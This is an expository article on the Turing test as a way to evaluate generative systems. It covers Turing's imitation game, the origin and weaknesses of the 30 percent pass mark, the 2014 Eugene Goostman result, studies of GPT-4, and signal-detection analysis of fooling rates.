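# The Turing test as a way to judge generative systems, and its 30 percent pass mark

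## How a conversation game became a way to grade machine output

In a Turing test, a person tries to tell whether a hidden conversation partner, or the unseen maker of a piece of work, is a human or a machine. It is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described the original version in 1950 and called it "the imitation game". Turing was interested in whether computers could think. Researchers have since used the same set-up for the more practical purpose of grading the output of generative systems, which are programs that produce new text, pictures or music on request. A program passes if people take its stories or songs for human work often enough. People disagree about how often that should be, and the best-known answer, 30 percent, goes back to a single sentence in Turing's paper.

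### The man, the woman and the machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought it would be absurd to answer this from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because that would amount to holding an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game whose outcome anyone could observe.

Turing first describes the game with three human players and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C) sits in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead C, and the woman tries to help. They communicate by typing, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't identify them by voice. In Turing's example, C asks X about the length of X's hair, and the man, who is X, describes a woman's haircut. The woman's best policy is probably to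 tell the truth. She can also insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

Now a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when the man was playing. This comparison has no fixed pass mark. If the man fools C in 40 rounds out of 100, the machine does well if it also fools C in about 40, but if he manages only 15, the standard is 15. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, treat this comparison as Turing's actual criterion and distinguish it from his forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) also makes the machine's success depend on the results of both games, the one with the man and the one with the computer.

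Most later versions dropped the man-woman game, with some basis in Turing's own paper. A few pages after introducing the game, he restated the question with the computer as A and a man as B, leaving out the woman. In the version most people now know, a machine pretends to be human while a human tries to convince the interrogator of the truth. This version has no human impersonator whose success rate can serve as a standard for the machine. Wellyanto and colleagues restored the human impersonator in a game where a language model and a person's friends each try to pass as that person.

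Typing hid the players' voices and also drew, Turing wrote, "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", so a machine would not be at a disadvantage for lacking a face or skin. Within that limit, the questions could be about anything. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he predicts that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine.

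Turing also admitted that the game was unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at the first long sum, but this would not show that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and still lose the game. Proudfoot (2024) writes in *The Turing Test* that, for Turing, doing well in the game was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the game was never a definition of thinking.

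### Three designs under one name

Three rather different procedures are now called the Turing test. In the descriptions below, the judge is the questioner and the witness, a word Turing used, is the hidden party.

The three-party test is the closest to the one Turing described in 1950. A judge questions one human and one machine at the same time and then picks the human. For example, a judge with two chat windows open might ask both witnesses what annoys them about their street. If one complains about a neighbour's drum kit and the other writes a balanced paragraph on parking, the judge might pick the first. A recent study at the University of California San Diego used this layout. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), the researcher Cameron Jones describes the judge's split screen and says judges knew that one witness was a human and the other an AI.

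In a two-party test, the judge meets a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing proposed something close to this in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with a jury in place of the lone interrogator. Each jury was to judge "quite a number of times", and on some of those occasions it would really be dealing with a man. Proudfoot recounts Turing's concern that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that the judge could ask anything at all and that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human.

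The two-party test removes the direct comparison between two sets of answers, so the judge must rely on a general idea of how people write. Researchers often accept this loss deliberately. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) gives two reasons for using a single witness: the design is easier to run, and the result does not depend on how humanlike the other player happens to be. The second reason matters because a machine can win a round of a three-party test when its human opponent is curt or strange.

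There is some evidence that comparison helps judges tell machines from people. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues had people read chat transcripts and say who had written the lines. Readers took machines for human 57 percent of the time when both speakers were machines, and 44 percent of the time when the other speaker was a person. The researchers thought this fitted the idea that judges compare speakers better than they rate one in isolation, but they also suspected that the machines wrote differently when they had a human partner, so the evidence is only suggestive.

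In the finished-work test, the judge sees a completed text, picture or piece of music and cannot question its maker. For example, a judge might read an unsigned 200-word story about a lighthouse keeper and tick "person" or "machine". If the keeper's dog changes colour halfway through, the judge cannot ask why.

A test that shows the judge only finished work leaves out the chance to question its maker, which Turing's paper illustrates with a sonnet. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered with an imaginary oral examination, which he described as the game with player B left out. The examiner asks the poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the poet replies that it would not scan. The examiner points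 out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought such questions show whether someone understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

Judges may be less accurate when they read a conversation than when they ask the questions themselves. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students 500 conversations to read from an earlier live two-party test. The students were right 48.6 percent of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 64.8 percent for the original questioners. They still identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine in 85 percent of cases. But they judged the best witness built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to be human 78 percent of the time, and real people only 58.2 percent. The students came from a university subject pool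 and the questioners from social media, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

In an earlier version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues found a much larger difference. People who read finished chats did little better than chance, while people who questioned a human and the language model GPT-3.5 side by side identified the human every time. Questioning may not explain the whole difference, because the live judges could also compare the two directly and choose their own topics, which the readers could not. GPT-3.5 is also a weak model by present standards. The result is better evidence that a test's design can change the verdict than of how much questioning alone helps.

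### Counting the judgements

Turing expected somebody to use many interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. Four terms cover most of what organisers now count. Take an invented two-party test of a chatbot, with 200 judgements in all:

| Hidden witness | Judge answers "human" | Judge answers "machine" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Human | 70 | 30 | 100 |

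The fooling rate is the share of judgements of the machine in which the judge takes it for human, here 40 percent. The human pass rate is the share of judgements of real people in which the judge takes them for human, here 70 percent. This rate is almost never 100 percent, because judges who know that machines are taking part will mistake some of the humans for machines.

The pass mark is the fooling rate at which the organisers declare that a machine has passed. On the same judgements, this chatbot passes if the mark is 30 percent but fails if it is 50 percent. It fails more clearly if the organisers require it to match the human pass rate.

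Chance level is the score expected from pure guessing. A judge who tossed a coin for every witness would end up with roughly 50 in each of the four cells. The judges in the table did better. They were right 60 times about the machine and 70 times about the humans, which is 65 percent overall. Zhang and colleagues report an average of this kind as "imitation detectability". It runs from 0.5, where judges cannot tell the sources apart, to 1.0, where they always can.

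The human pass rate belongs in the table because judges can favor one answer. Suppose a very suspicious group answers "human" only 20 percent of the time, whether a person or a machine is typing. The machine's fooling rate is then 20 percent, which looks poor even though the judges cannot tell it from a person. A trusting group that answers "human" 70 percent of the time would give the same machine a fooling rate of 70 percent. The jurors Turing worried about, who say "machine" every time, would give both the machine and every human a rate of zero.

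A three-party test does not have this problem in the same form. The judge must pick one of the two witnesses as the human, and the fooling rate is also called the win rate. If the machine wins 40 rounds in 100, the human wins the other 60, and guessing gives each of them 50. A fooling rate of 40 percent therefore means different things in the two designs, and readers need to know which design a reported rate comes from.

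### Work with no answer key

An imitation game is used to grade story generators because the usual ways of marking a machine need a right answer. A program that adds numbers or names the capital of Peru is either right or wrong, but a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper has countless good answers, and no list of them exists to mark against.

Even simple tasks have this problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of naming the objects in a photograph. Two people may list different objects and both be correct. Automatic scores often compare a machine's answer with answers that people gave earlier. BLEU, for instance, which began in machine translation, counts the word sequences that a machine's sentence shares with human reference sentences, so it can give a good caption a low score for using different words. Asking judges to tell the machine's answers from people's avoids the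 difficulty because nobody has to decide which answer is correct.

The substitute is also practical. Judges need no marking scheme, and the same question works for a limerick or a string quartet. By the time of the survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022), human evaluation of chatbots generally followed the Turing pattern, and Proudfoot lists Turing-style tests of creativity, musical intelligence and computer graphics. The fooling rate also gives developers a number to track. In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, Grosz (2012) objected that the Turing test makes no allowance for partial success. That is a fair criticism of a bare pass or fail, but a team whose fooling rate rises from 20 to 35 percent between versions has still learned something.

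In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (final version 2026), Zhang and colleagues found that how well a system imitated people had very little to do with how well it scored on conventional measures of performance. They concluded that imitation is worth measuring separately. Their finding also suggests that a fooling rate is a poor replacement for conventional measures where they exist, which gives some reason for caution in using it where they do not. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the San Diego study, says of the Turing test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

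Turing left much of the procedure open. Proudfoot notes that he set no length for the game and no number of rounds, and scholars still argue over how he meant it to be scored. Anyone who runs such a test on a story generator therefore has to set a pass mark and decide how many judges to use, since a fooling rate of 40 percent could easily be luck with ten judges but not with 1,000. They also have to decide whether the judges will be students, paid online workers or magazine editors. Finally, they have to word the question, because a reader who is asked which of two stories a person wrote may well pick a different one from a reader who is asked which is better.

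## Where the 30 percent pass mark came from and how it is used

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of "making the right identification after five minutes ...". People who later organised tests adopted the remaining 30 percent as the pass mark, though Turing never wrote that a machine passes by fooling that share of its judges.

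### What Turing said about success

Turing's prediction is one of several passages that could supply a criterion for passing the test, and the criteria differ. Another passage, in the opening section of the 1950 paper, requires the machine to succeed as often as a man pretending to be a woman. In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland treats the man-woman game as part of the procedure for scoring the test.

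The 70 percent sentence comes several pages later, where Turing explains "my own beliefs" before he answers objections. In it, he predicts what programmers will be able to do by about the year 2000, on computers that can store about a billion binary digits. He then defends publishing conjectures, which he thinks is harmless as long as the author clearly distinguishes them from proved facts.

In the 1952 BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing said that a "considerable proportion" of a jury had to be "taken in by the pretence", but he gave no number. The phrase might mean four jurors out of twelve, or seven.

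IEEE Spectrum reports that in the broadcast Turing expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", the mathematician Max Newman's phrase. That means 2052 at the earliest, whereas his 1950 prediction was for about 2000. He may have seen a 30 percent error rate after five minutes as a stage on the way to real success half a century later. He may also have become more pessimistic by 1952, so it is unclear from the broadcast how he meant the earlier figure.

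The same machine can pass or fail depending on which passage is used to judge it. A program that fools 32 out of 100 interrogators after five minutes has done what Turing predicted, but it falls well short of the man in the man-woman game if he fools 45 out of 100. A program that fools only 20 would miss the 30 percent mark but still match the man if he also fools 20.

Some scholars doubt that Turing meant to set a pass mark. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out that he kept changing the conditions, with player B variously a woman, a man or another machine, and concludes that he was using the game as a thought experiment. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) also treats the many variants as a sign that the game illustrates a larger argument about computers. This seems right about Turing's main purpose. He did imagine running the game with several interrogators and compiling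 the results, but he set the idea aside because he was asking about computers that could be built one day, not those that already existed.

*Passed the Turing Test* accepts that researchers have used the game as a criterion and a goal since the early days of AI. Using it that way requires a line between passing and failing, and Turing's prediction was the only place in his paper that gave a percentage.

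### From prediction to target

In 2003, the computer scientist Jim Gray turned the figure into a target. His list of long-range research goals for computing included a system that could win the imitation game 30 percent of the time. The goal is unobjectionable, but it made Turing's guess about the year 2000 easier to read as a definition of winning.

The Loebner Prize had a similar effect. In this annual contest, judges talked to programs through a terminal and tried to work out whether they were human. The contest's own rule required a program to fool half the judges, but outsiders measured the entrants against Turing's prediction anyway. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) described the prize as one for fulfilling the half of that prediction about conversation. It noted that Turing had been strikingly accurate about memory, because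 home computers with roughly a billion bits became common around the end of the century. No program had yet fulfilled the conversational half. The chatbot Elbot held the record, having convinced 3 of 12 interrogators in 2008.

Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges, or 25 percent. A fourth would have raised its score to 33 percent, so with a panel of that size, a program had to fool four judges to reach the 30 percent mark.

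Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the University of Reading tests that were part of the 2008 contest, and organised another round at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth. The best program there, Eugene Goostman, narrowly missed 30 percent. The five programs as a group did much worse. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* that judges took the machine for human in 8 of the 60 tests that paired it with a person (13 percent). In 30 one-to-one tests, judges called the machine human 5 times (17 percent) and answered "unsure" twice.

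Shah and colleagues counted the two unsure answers as mistakes by the judge, which raised the one-to-one figure to 23 percent. This made little difference in 2012, but in 2014 whether a program had passed depended on the same counting rule.

### The Royal Society event of June 2014

Warwick and Shah held a larger event, with 30 judges and five programs, at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. It had six sessions, each with five judges and five hidden humans. In every round a judge chatted with one human and one program at the same time, on the left and right of a screen, and the organisers cut both chats off after five minutes. Each judge met every program once during a session, so the event produced 150 paired chats.

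Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that the judges knew every pair contained one human and one machine. The judges could ask about anything, as long as they were polite. The hidden humans were unpaid and were told only to be themselves and not to reveal their identities.

Unusually for a paired test, judges marked each witness separately as human, machine or unsure, rather than having to pick which of the two was human. They could therefore call both human while knowing that one was not. If judges thought a witness was a machine, they also scored how humanlike it was out of 100. If they thought it was a person, they guessed the person's sex, age group and whether English was their first language.

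Goostman came first, with 10 of its 30 judges (33 percent) failing to identify it as a machine. Elbot scored 27 percent, JFred 20, Ultra Hal 13 and Cleverbot 7. Overall, judges failed to identify the machine in 30 of the 150 chats, or 20 percent.

Vladimir Veselov and his team had written Goostman as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, with a guinea pig called Bill. A boy of that age writing in a foreign language could be excused for clumsy English and gaps in his knowledge. When one judge asked about his weight, the program answered that his grandfather had taught him not to volunteer information about himself. When another asked what he could see from his bedroom window, it said he had never been to London and then seemed to struggle to remember the name of Big Ben.

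The excuses may have mattered less than critics later assumed. In seven of the ten published transcripts, Goostman gives neither its age nor its country. Warwick and Shah mention only one judge who guessed that Goostman was a teenage boy with English as a second language, the description closest to the character. Another judge took it for a teenage girl, and a third for an adult man who was a native English speaker.

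In all ten transcripts, Goostman asks about the judge's job or home. Four of them contain the same sentence, in which the boy says he forgot to ask where the judge is from. Warwick and Shah thought these stock questions helped because they let the program steer the conversation. They thought its persona and occasional spelling mistakes helped too.

The human witnesses were often rather dull. One briefly gave only his height, weight and age. Another told a judge that her most painful memory was doing badly in her school exams, and the judge decided that she was a machine. Judges also spent more of their time on Goostman. In the ten transcripts, they each sent it between four and nine messages, about six on average, and sent the human between three and six. That gave them little evidence, and a judge who typed slowly could spend the five minutes on greetings and the weather, as several more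 or less did.

### Counting the ten judges again

Warwick and Shah report that, of the ten judges who failed to identify Goostman as a machine, six marked it as human and four marked it as unsure. The score depends heavily on how the organisers count the four unsure verdicts, and on whether they also count mistakes about the human witness.

| What counts as a wrong identification | Judges out of 30 | Share |
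|---|---:|---:|
| Goostman marked human, and the real human marked machine | 2 | 7% |
| Goostman marked human | 6 | 20% |
| Goostman marked human or unsure | 10 | 33% |
| Any wrong or unsure verdict on either witness | 13 | 43% |

Only the bottom two rows exceed 30 percent. Leaving out the four undecided judges raises Goostman's score only to 23 percent, or 6 out of 26.

Warwick and Shah reject the 43 percent figure because it includes three judges who correctly identified Goostman as a machine and misjudged only the human. They did not want to credit a program for the oddness of its human rival. They call their own count the strict one. It is stricter than the 43 percent count but more generous than counting only the judges who thought Goostman was human.

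One argument for their rule is that Turing's prediction was about the chance of making the right identification, and a judge who writes "unsure" has not made one. But Turing's interrogator did not have that option. The 1950 game ends with the interrogator saying which player is which, so a judge with doubts has to guess, and some of those guesses will be right.

We can roughly estimate from the published verdicts what would have happened if the judges had been forced to choose which witness was human. Two judges marked Goostman human and the person a machine. A third marked the person a machine and was unsure about Goostman, so would presumably have chosen Goostman too. Seven gave both witnesses the same verdict and would have needed some way to break the tie. The other 20 leaned toward the person. Goostman would have won between 3 and 10 of its 30 rounds, and about 22 percent of them if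 the seven tied judges had tossed a coin. It would have needed at least six of those seven to reach 30 percent.

Judges marked the real person as human in 23 of the 30 chats that involved Goostman, a pass rate of 77 percent. Goostman's rate on the same measure was 20 percent. This gap makes it hard to say that the judges could not tell the program from a person, even though Goostman passed under the organisers' rule.

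Accounts of the test soon stopped mentioning the undecided judges. Imperial College London's contemporary news item *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that the program had convinced 10 out of 30 judges that it was a real person, although the item was written to dispute the result.

### Was it a pass?

The University of Reading announced on 8 June that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2014) quotes Warwick, who thought this event differed from earlier ones because it had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, unrestricted conversations and independent verification.

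None of these reasons explains why the mark should be 30 percent. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) gives the fullest defence of that figure. The paper grants that Turing's sentence reads like a prediction, but argues that it is the only place where he directly stated parameters for the game. Organisers who want to run Turing's test, rather than somebody else's improvement on it, should therefore use them. The paper also takes the 1952 jury to mean that a test needs at least twelve judges, but not hundreds.

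They word the rule in two slightly different ways. Here they require judges to be wrong at least 30 percent of the time, while in *Can machines think?* they require more than 30 percent. With 30 judges, nine errors would pass under the first wording and fail under the second. Turing's "not more than 70 per cent" matches the first. Ten judges were wrong about Goostman, which is enough to pass under either wording.

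The defence has some practical appeal, because using Turing's number prevents organisers from choosing one that suits their favourite program. It is weaker as a reading of the paper. The paper's opening section gives a way to arrive at a number, by running the man-woman game, but nobody did this at the Royal Society. The sentence that gives the 70 percent figure also gives a storage capacity, which no organiser has enforced as a limit. If the percentage and the five minutes are rules because Turing stated them there, it is unclear why the storage capacity isn't one too.

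A more basic objection is that judges should do no better than chance against a machine that nobody can distinguish from a person. Judges still catch a program 70 percent of the time if it exactly meets Turing's prediction, and 20 of the 30 judges caught Goostman. Warwick and Shah would answer that other people may prefer a harder test, but that it is not the one Turing described. They would be assuming that his prediction describes the test, which is the point in dispute.

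The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to using a percentage at all. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, he calls the prediction a throwaway remark about progress. For Harnad, passing means having the full verbal abilities of a real pen pal, so that nobody could tell the difference, over a lifetime if need be. He considered fooling some people for five minutes a party game, and he was ready to believe that programs could already win it.

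Harnad's standard is closer to what most people would mean by a machine that can really converse. But no one can run a lifelong test, so any experiment has to stop somewhere and count something. Harnad himself allows that success will come by degrees. His title also draws on Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by an opinion poll. That remark was only about defining the word, and Turing was content for interrogators' results to be collected as statistics.

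Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, said that the test had obviously not been passed and that reporting it as passed devalued serious AI research. According to the Imperial College London news item, Turing's standard was the comparison with the man-woman game, and 30 percent was only what he believed machines would achieve by 2000, not a pass mark he set. The item also describes PARRY, a chatbot that imitated a patient with schizophrenia and fooled 48 percent of psychiatrists in 1972, which means that by a 30 percent standard the test had been passed 42 years before Goostman.

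Warwick and Shah reply mainly to Shanahan's remark that human-level AI was still a long way off. They agree but say this has nothing to do with passing the test, because Turing never offered the game as a measure of human-like intelligence. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a pass must mean human-level AI, but it doesn't address the point about the pass mark. Warwick presumably insisted on unrestricted conversation to rule out cases like PARRY's, where the judges expected a psychiatric patient and could put strange answers down to illness.

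Kurzweil thought Goostman had a restriction of the same kind, because a 13-year-old writing in a second language cannot reasonably be expected to answer many of the questions a judge might ask an adult. He also tried the program himself and found it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl of two if he added two more, it replied that it had forgotten the exact number.

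Turing's rules support the organisers on the persona, because he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. IEEE Spectrum notes that these would include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture, though the same article denies that Goostman passed. On the marbles, Warwick and Shah point out that people who visit a chatbot online already know what they are talking to, whereas a judge has to find out. They recall that an Oxford philosopher and his students got only five of nine tests right in 2008, though he wrote afterwards that telling the machines from the humans had been easy.

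The time limit is harder to defend. Turing specified five minutes, but it is unclear whether he meant five minutes for each witness or for both together. The AI researcher Donald Michie assumed about two and a half minutes each, which is what the Royal Society judges had on average. Warwick and Shah say this matters little to their argument. They also explain that they kept to five minutes because the programs of the day were not ready for anything longer, and that it would be extremely difficult for a program to keep up the pretence for twenty. A pass under those conditions shows that a program can get through a short exchange of pleasantries, which was already fairly clear from the transcripts.

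### Stricter rules

People with money at stake and time to negotiate have chosen much tougher terms. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil says they took months to agree on the rules, which appear in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

The wager uses three judges, three human witnesses and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life histories, so a character like Goostman's would be allowed, but it would have to stay convincing for two hours with each judge.

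The computer must then meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must say it is human. Second, the judges rank the four candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, so it meets the second condition if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

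The ranking addresses a weakness in the two-of-three rule. Judges may call any number of candidates human, so a lenient panel could pass all four, and the computer would meet the first requirement without having done anything impressive. Ranking makes the judges compare the computer with the people. At the Royal Society, a similar requirement would have separated the judges who preferred Goostman from those who simply marked everyone human.

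The wager's pass mark of two out of three judges is fairly close to how real people do, since judges marked 77 percent of Goostman's human rivals as human. The 30 percent mark is well below that. With only three judges, a single change of mind moves the wager's result by 33 points, so the strictness of its rules comes from the length of the interviews and not from the amount of data.

A low pass mark can be sensible if the task is hard enough. In Edward Feigenbaum's expert version of the test, a machine competes against a leading specialist and needs to win only one time in three. Turing's prediction assumed average interrogators and five minutes of questioning, and a 30 percent success rate means much less there than it would against a specialist's questions.

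### The 30 percent figure in a study of art criticism

Researchers were still using the figure in 2025, long after language models had overtaken chatbots like Goostman. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), Arita, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether people could tell machine-written art criticism from criticism by human experts. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a summary of the philosopher Noël Carroll's theory of criticism and short accounts of 15 other critical approaches, then had it write about five paintings. The human critiques came mostly from Smarthistory, an educational website written by art experts.

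Visitors to a public science event in October 2024 saw a painting with two critiques, one written by a person and one by a machine, and guessed which was the person's. They were right in 51.4 percent of the 60 valid responses, so they mistook the machine's critique for the human one nearly half the time.

One painting pulled the average down. The human critique of Goya's portrait of the family of Carlos IV was a single satirical line, often attributed to the writer Théophile Gautier, that compares the picture to one of a grocer who has won the lottery. Many visitors assumed a machine had misread the image. Without this painting, accuracy rises to 56.3 percent.

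Arita and colleagues then compare both results with what they call Turing's original benchmark of 30 percent and find that the machine passes comfortably. But Turing's prediction was about an interrogator who could ask questions for five minutes, and these visitors could not ask the critic anything. Arita and colleagues also say that Goostman convinced 33 percent of its judges that it was human, but that figure includes four undecided judges along with the six who were convinced.

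The benchmark also makes the result look weaker than it is. On four of the five paintings, the visitors' answers did not differ significantly from guessing, which is a much stronger finding than a pass at 30 percent. If the visitors had picked the right critique 70 percent of the time, the machine would still have passed by the same rule, but the sensible conclusion would have been that people could usually tell the difference.

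How the researchers prepared the texts probably matters more than the pass mark. They discarded paintings that the model recognised and regenerated any machine critique with obvious factual errors. They also had a model rearrange the Smarthistory texts into three paragraphs and remove whatever a viewer could not infer from the picture, such as the artist's name or the historical background. Visitors said they relied most on knowledge and content when deciding who had written a critique, and they associated detailed background knowledge with a human author. The editing had already removed much of that knowledge from the Smarthistory texts.

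## What a fooling rate can show statistically

If a machine answers exactly as a person would, the judge in a three-party test can only guess which of the two is human, and the machine wins half of its rounds. A fooling rate of 50 percent therefore marks indistinguishability in this design. Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, proposes this mark and considers 30 percent too low.

In a two-party test, no fixed score shows that a machine is indistinguishable from a human, because the score also depends on how suspicious the judges are. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, say that a machine with a good two-party score might be easily mistaken for a human, whereas a machine that wins half of its three-party rounds is indistinguishable from a human. They add that three-party judges know how many humans to expect, while a judge who meets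 one witness at a time may wrongly suspect that nearly all of them are machines.

For two-party tests, Walsh suggests that a machine should pass only if no judge identifies it as a machine. Walsh concedes that this may be too strict, since people make mistakes, and offers 90 percent as a milder pass mark. Real people would probably fail both versions, because judges in the best-known two-party test of GPT-4 identified the human participants as human only 67 percent of the time.

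### GPT-4 in 2024

That test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had about 400 judges, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge questioned one witness for up to five minutes. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to play a young person who typed carelessly, used some slang and did not take the game very seriously. They also delayed its messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

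Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54 of 100 conversations, the older GPT-3.5 in about 50 percent and ELIZA in 22 percent. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because 54 percent was not significantly different from chance. But the same judges took real people for human 67 percent of the time, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person should have scored about the same rate.

Signal detection theory separates the judges' skill from their suspicion. In this theory, each witness gives the judge an impression of humanness, and these impressions follow one bell curve for people and another for the machine. The judge answers "human" when an impression is above some cut-off. Suspicious judges have a high cut-off, which lowers both the fooling rate and the human pass rate but doesn't change the distance between the two curves. This distance, in standard deviations, is the judges'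 sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime").

The calculation uses a function z(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For GPT-4 in 2024:

d′ = z(human pass rate) − z(fooling rate) = z(0.67) − z(0.54) ≈ 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34

A d′ of zero would mean that judges could not tell GPT-4 from a person at all. At 0.34, a judge with no leaning toward either answer would be right about 57 percent of the time. The same sensitivity can produce very different fooling rates, as the two invented groups in this table show:

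| Judges | Real people taken for human | GPT-4 taken for human | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious (invented) | 40% | 28% | 0.34 |
| The 2024 judges | 67% | 54% | 0.34 |
| Trusting (invented) | 80% | 69% | 0.34 |

GPT-4 would fail with the suspicious group even at a 30 percent pass mark and would easily pass with the trusting group at 50 percent, although both groups are equally good at telling GPT-4 from a person.

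The evidence for the 13-point gap between GPT-4 and real people is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.017, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 times in 100. Recalculating from the published rates and numbers of games gives about 0.05. The reported value fits the gap between real people and GPT-3.5, so the paper may have printed the wrong model's figure. The 95 percent interval for GPT-4's d′ runs from about zero to 0.7, which is consistent with either no difference or a fairly large one.

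A larger study by the same researchers, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), gives a clearer answer. Volunteers on a public website judged the best-performing GPT-4 witness to be human in 49.7 percent of 855 games, and real people to be human in 66 percent of 793. This gives a d′ of about 0.42, and with so many games the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The volunteers found GPT-4 hard to recognise, but they did somewhat better than guessing.

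Jones and Bergen treat matching the human pass rate as a stricter test than reaching 50 percent. They worry that it may be unfair, because the machine has to deceive while people only have to be honest. That concern matters less when the aim is to find out whether judges can tell machines from people than when it is to reward the machine's skill.

### What a 30 percent mark tolerates

In a three-party test, the judge compares two impressions and picks the more human one. The difference between two varying impressions is itself more variable than either of them, by a factor of √2, so the formula becomes:

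d′ = √2 × z(share of correct picks)

Turing predicted that an interrogator would be right 70 percent of the time. If the interrogator is choosing between two witnesses, that corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of √2 × z(0.70), or about 0.74. A machine can therefore meet the 30 percent pass mark even when judges distinguish it from a person with more than twice the sensitivity they showed with GPT-4 in 2024.

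The formula also gives a rough comparison of the two designs. With a d′ of 0.34, GPT-4 would have won about 40 percent of its rounds in a three-party test. This assumes the two bell curves are equally wide and judges use the same information in both designs, which may not be true. The estimate is close for ELIZA, at least. Its 22 percent in the 2024 test gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a predicted win rate of 20 percent, and it won 23 percent when Jones and Bergen later put it in a three-party test with other judges.

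### Ten judges out of thirty

All these calculations treat the fooling rate as exact, but a rate measured with few judges is uncertain. Eugene Goostman passed in 2014 by fooling 10 of 30 judges, a rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 51 percent. The program's long-run rate could be well below the 30 percent mark, or about equal to chance.

A program that fools exactly 30 percent of judges in the long run has about a 41 percent chance of fooling at least ten in a group of 30. A program that fools 20 percent in the long run has a 6 percent chance of doing so.

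Announcing the best of several entrants in a contest makes it more likely that a program passes by luck. If five programs each have a long-run rate of 20 percent, the chance that at least one of them fools ten or more of 30 judges is about 27 percent. Testing the winner again with new judges would be a simple precaution. Measuring a rate near 30 percent to within 5 points either way, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 320 independent judgements.

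### When judges find no difference

A common statistical rule is that a machine passes if judges do not identify it significantly more often than chance. The rule is weak because a result can miss significance for lack of data. A program that fools only 2 of 10 judges would pass, because random guessing would produce a count that low slightly more than 5 percent of the time, just above the usual cutoff for significance. A program that fools 20 of 100 judges would clearly fail, although the rate is the same. Organisers who follow this rule can therefore improve a program's chances by recruiting fewer judges.

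Hayes and Ford made this objection more broadly in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. If a judge finds no difference between a machine and a person, there may be none, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions, and nobody can say how hard a judge has to look. Hayes and Ford also complained, as Grosz later did, that such a test can recognise only complete success. The measure d′ avoids this problem because it falls gradually as a machine improves.

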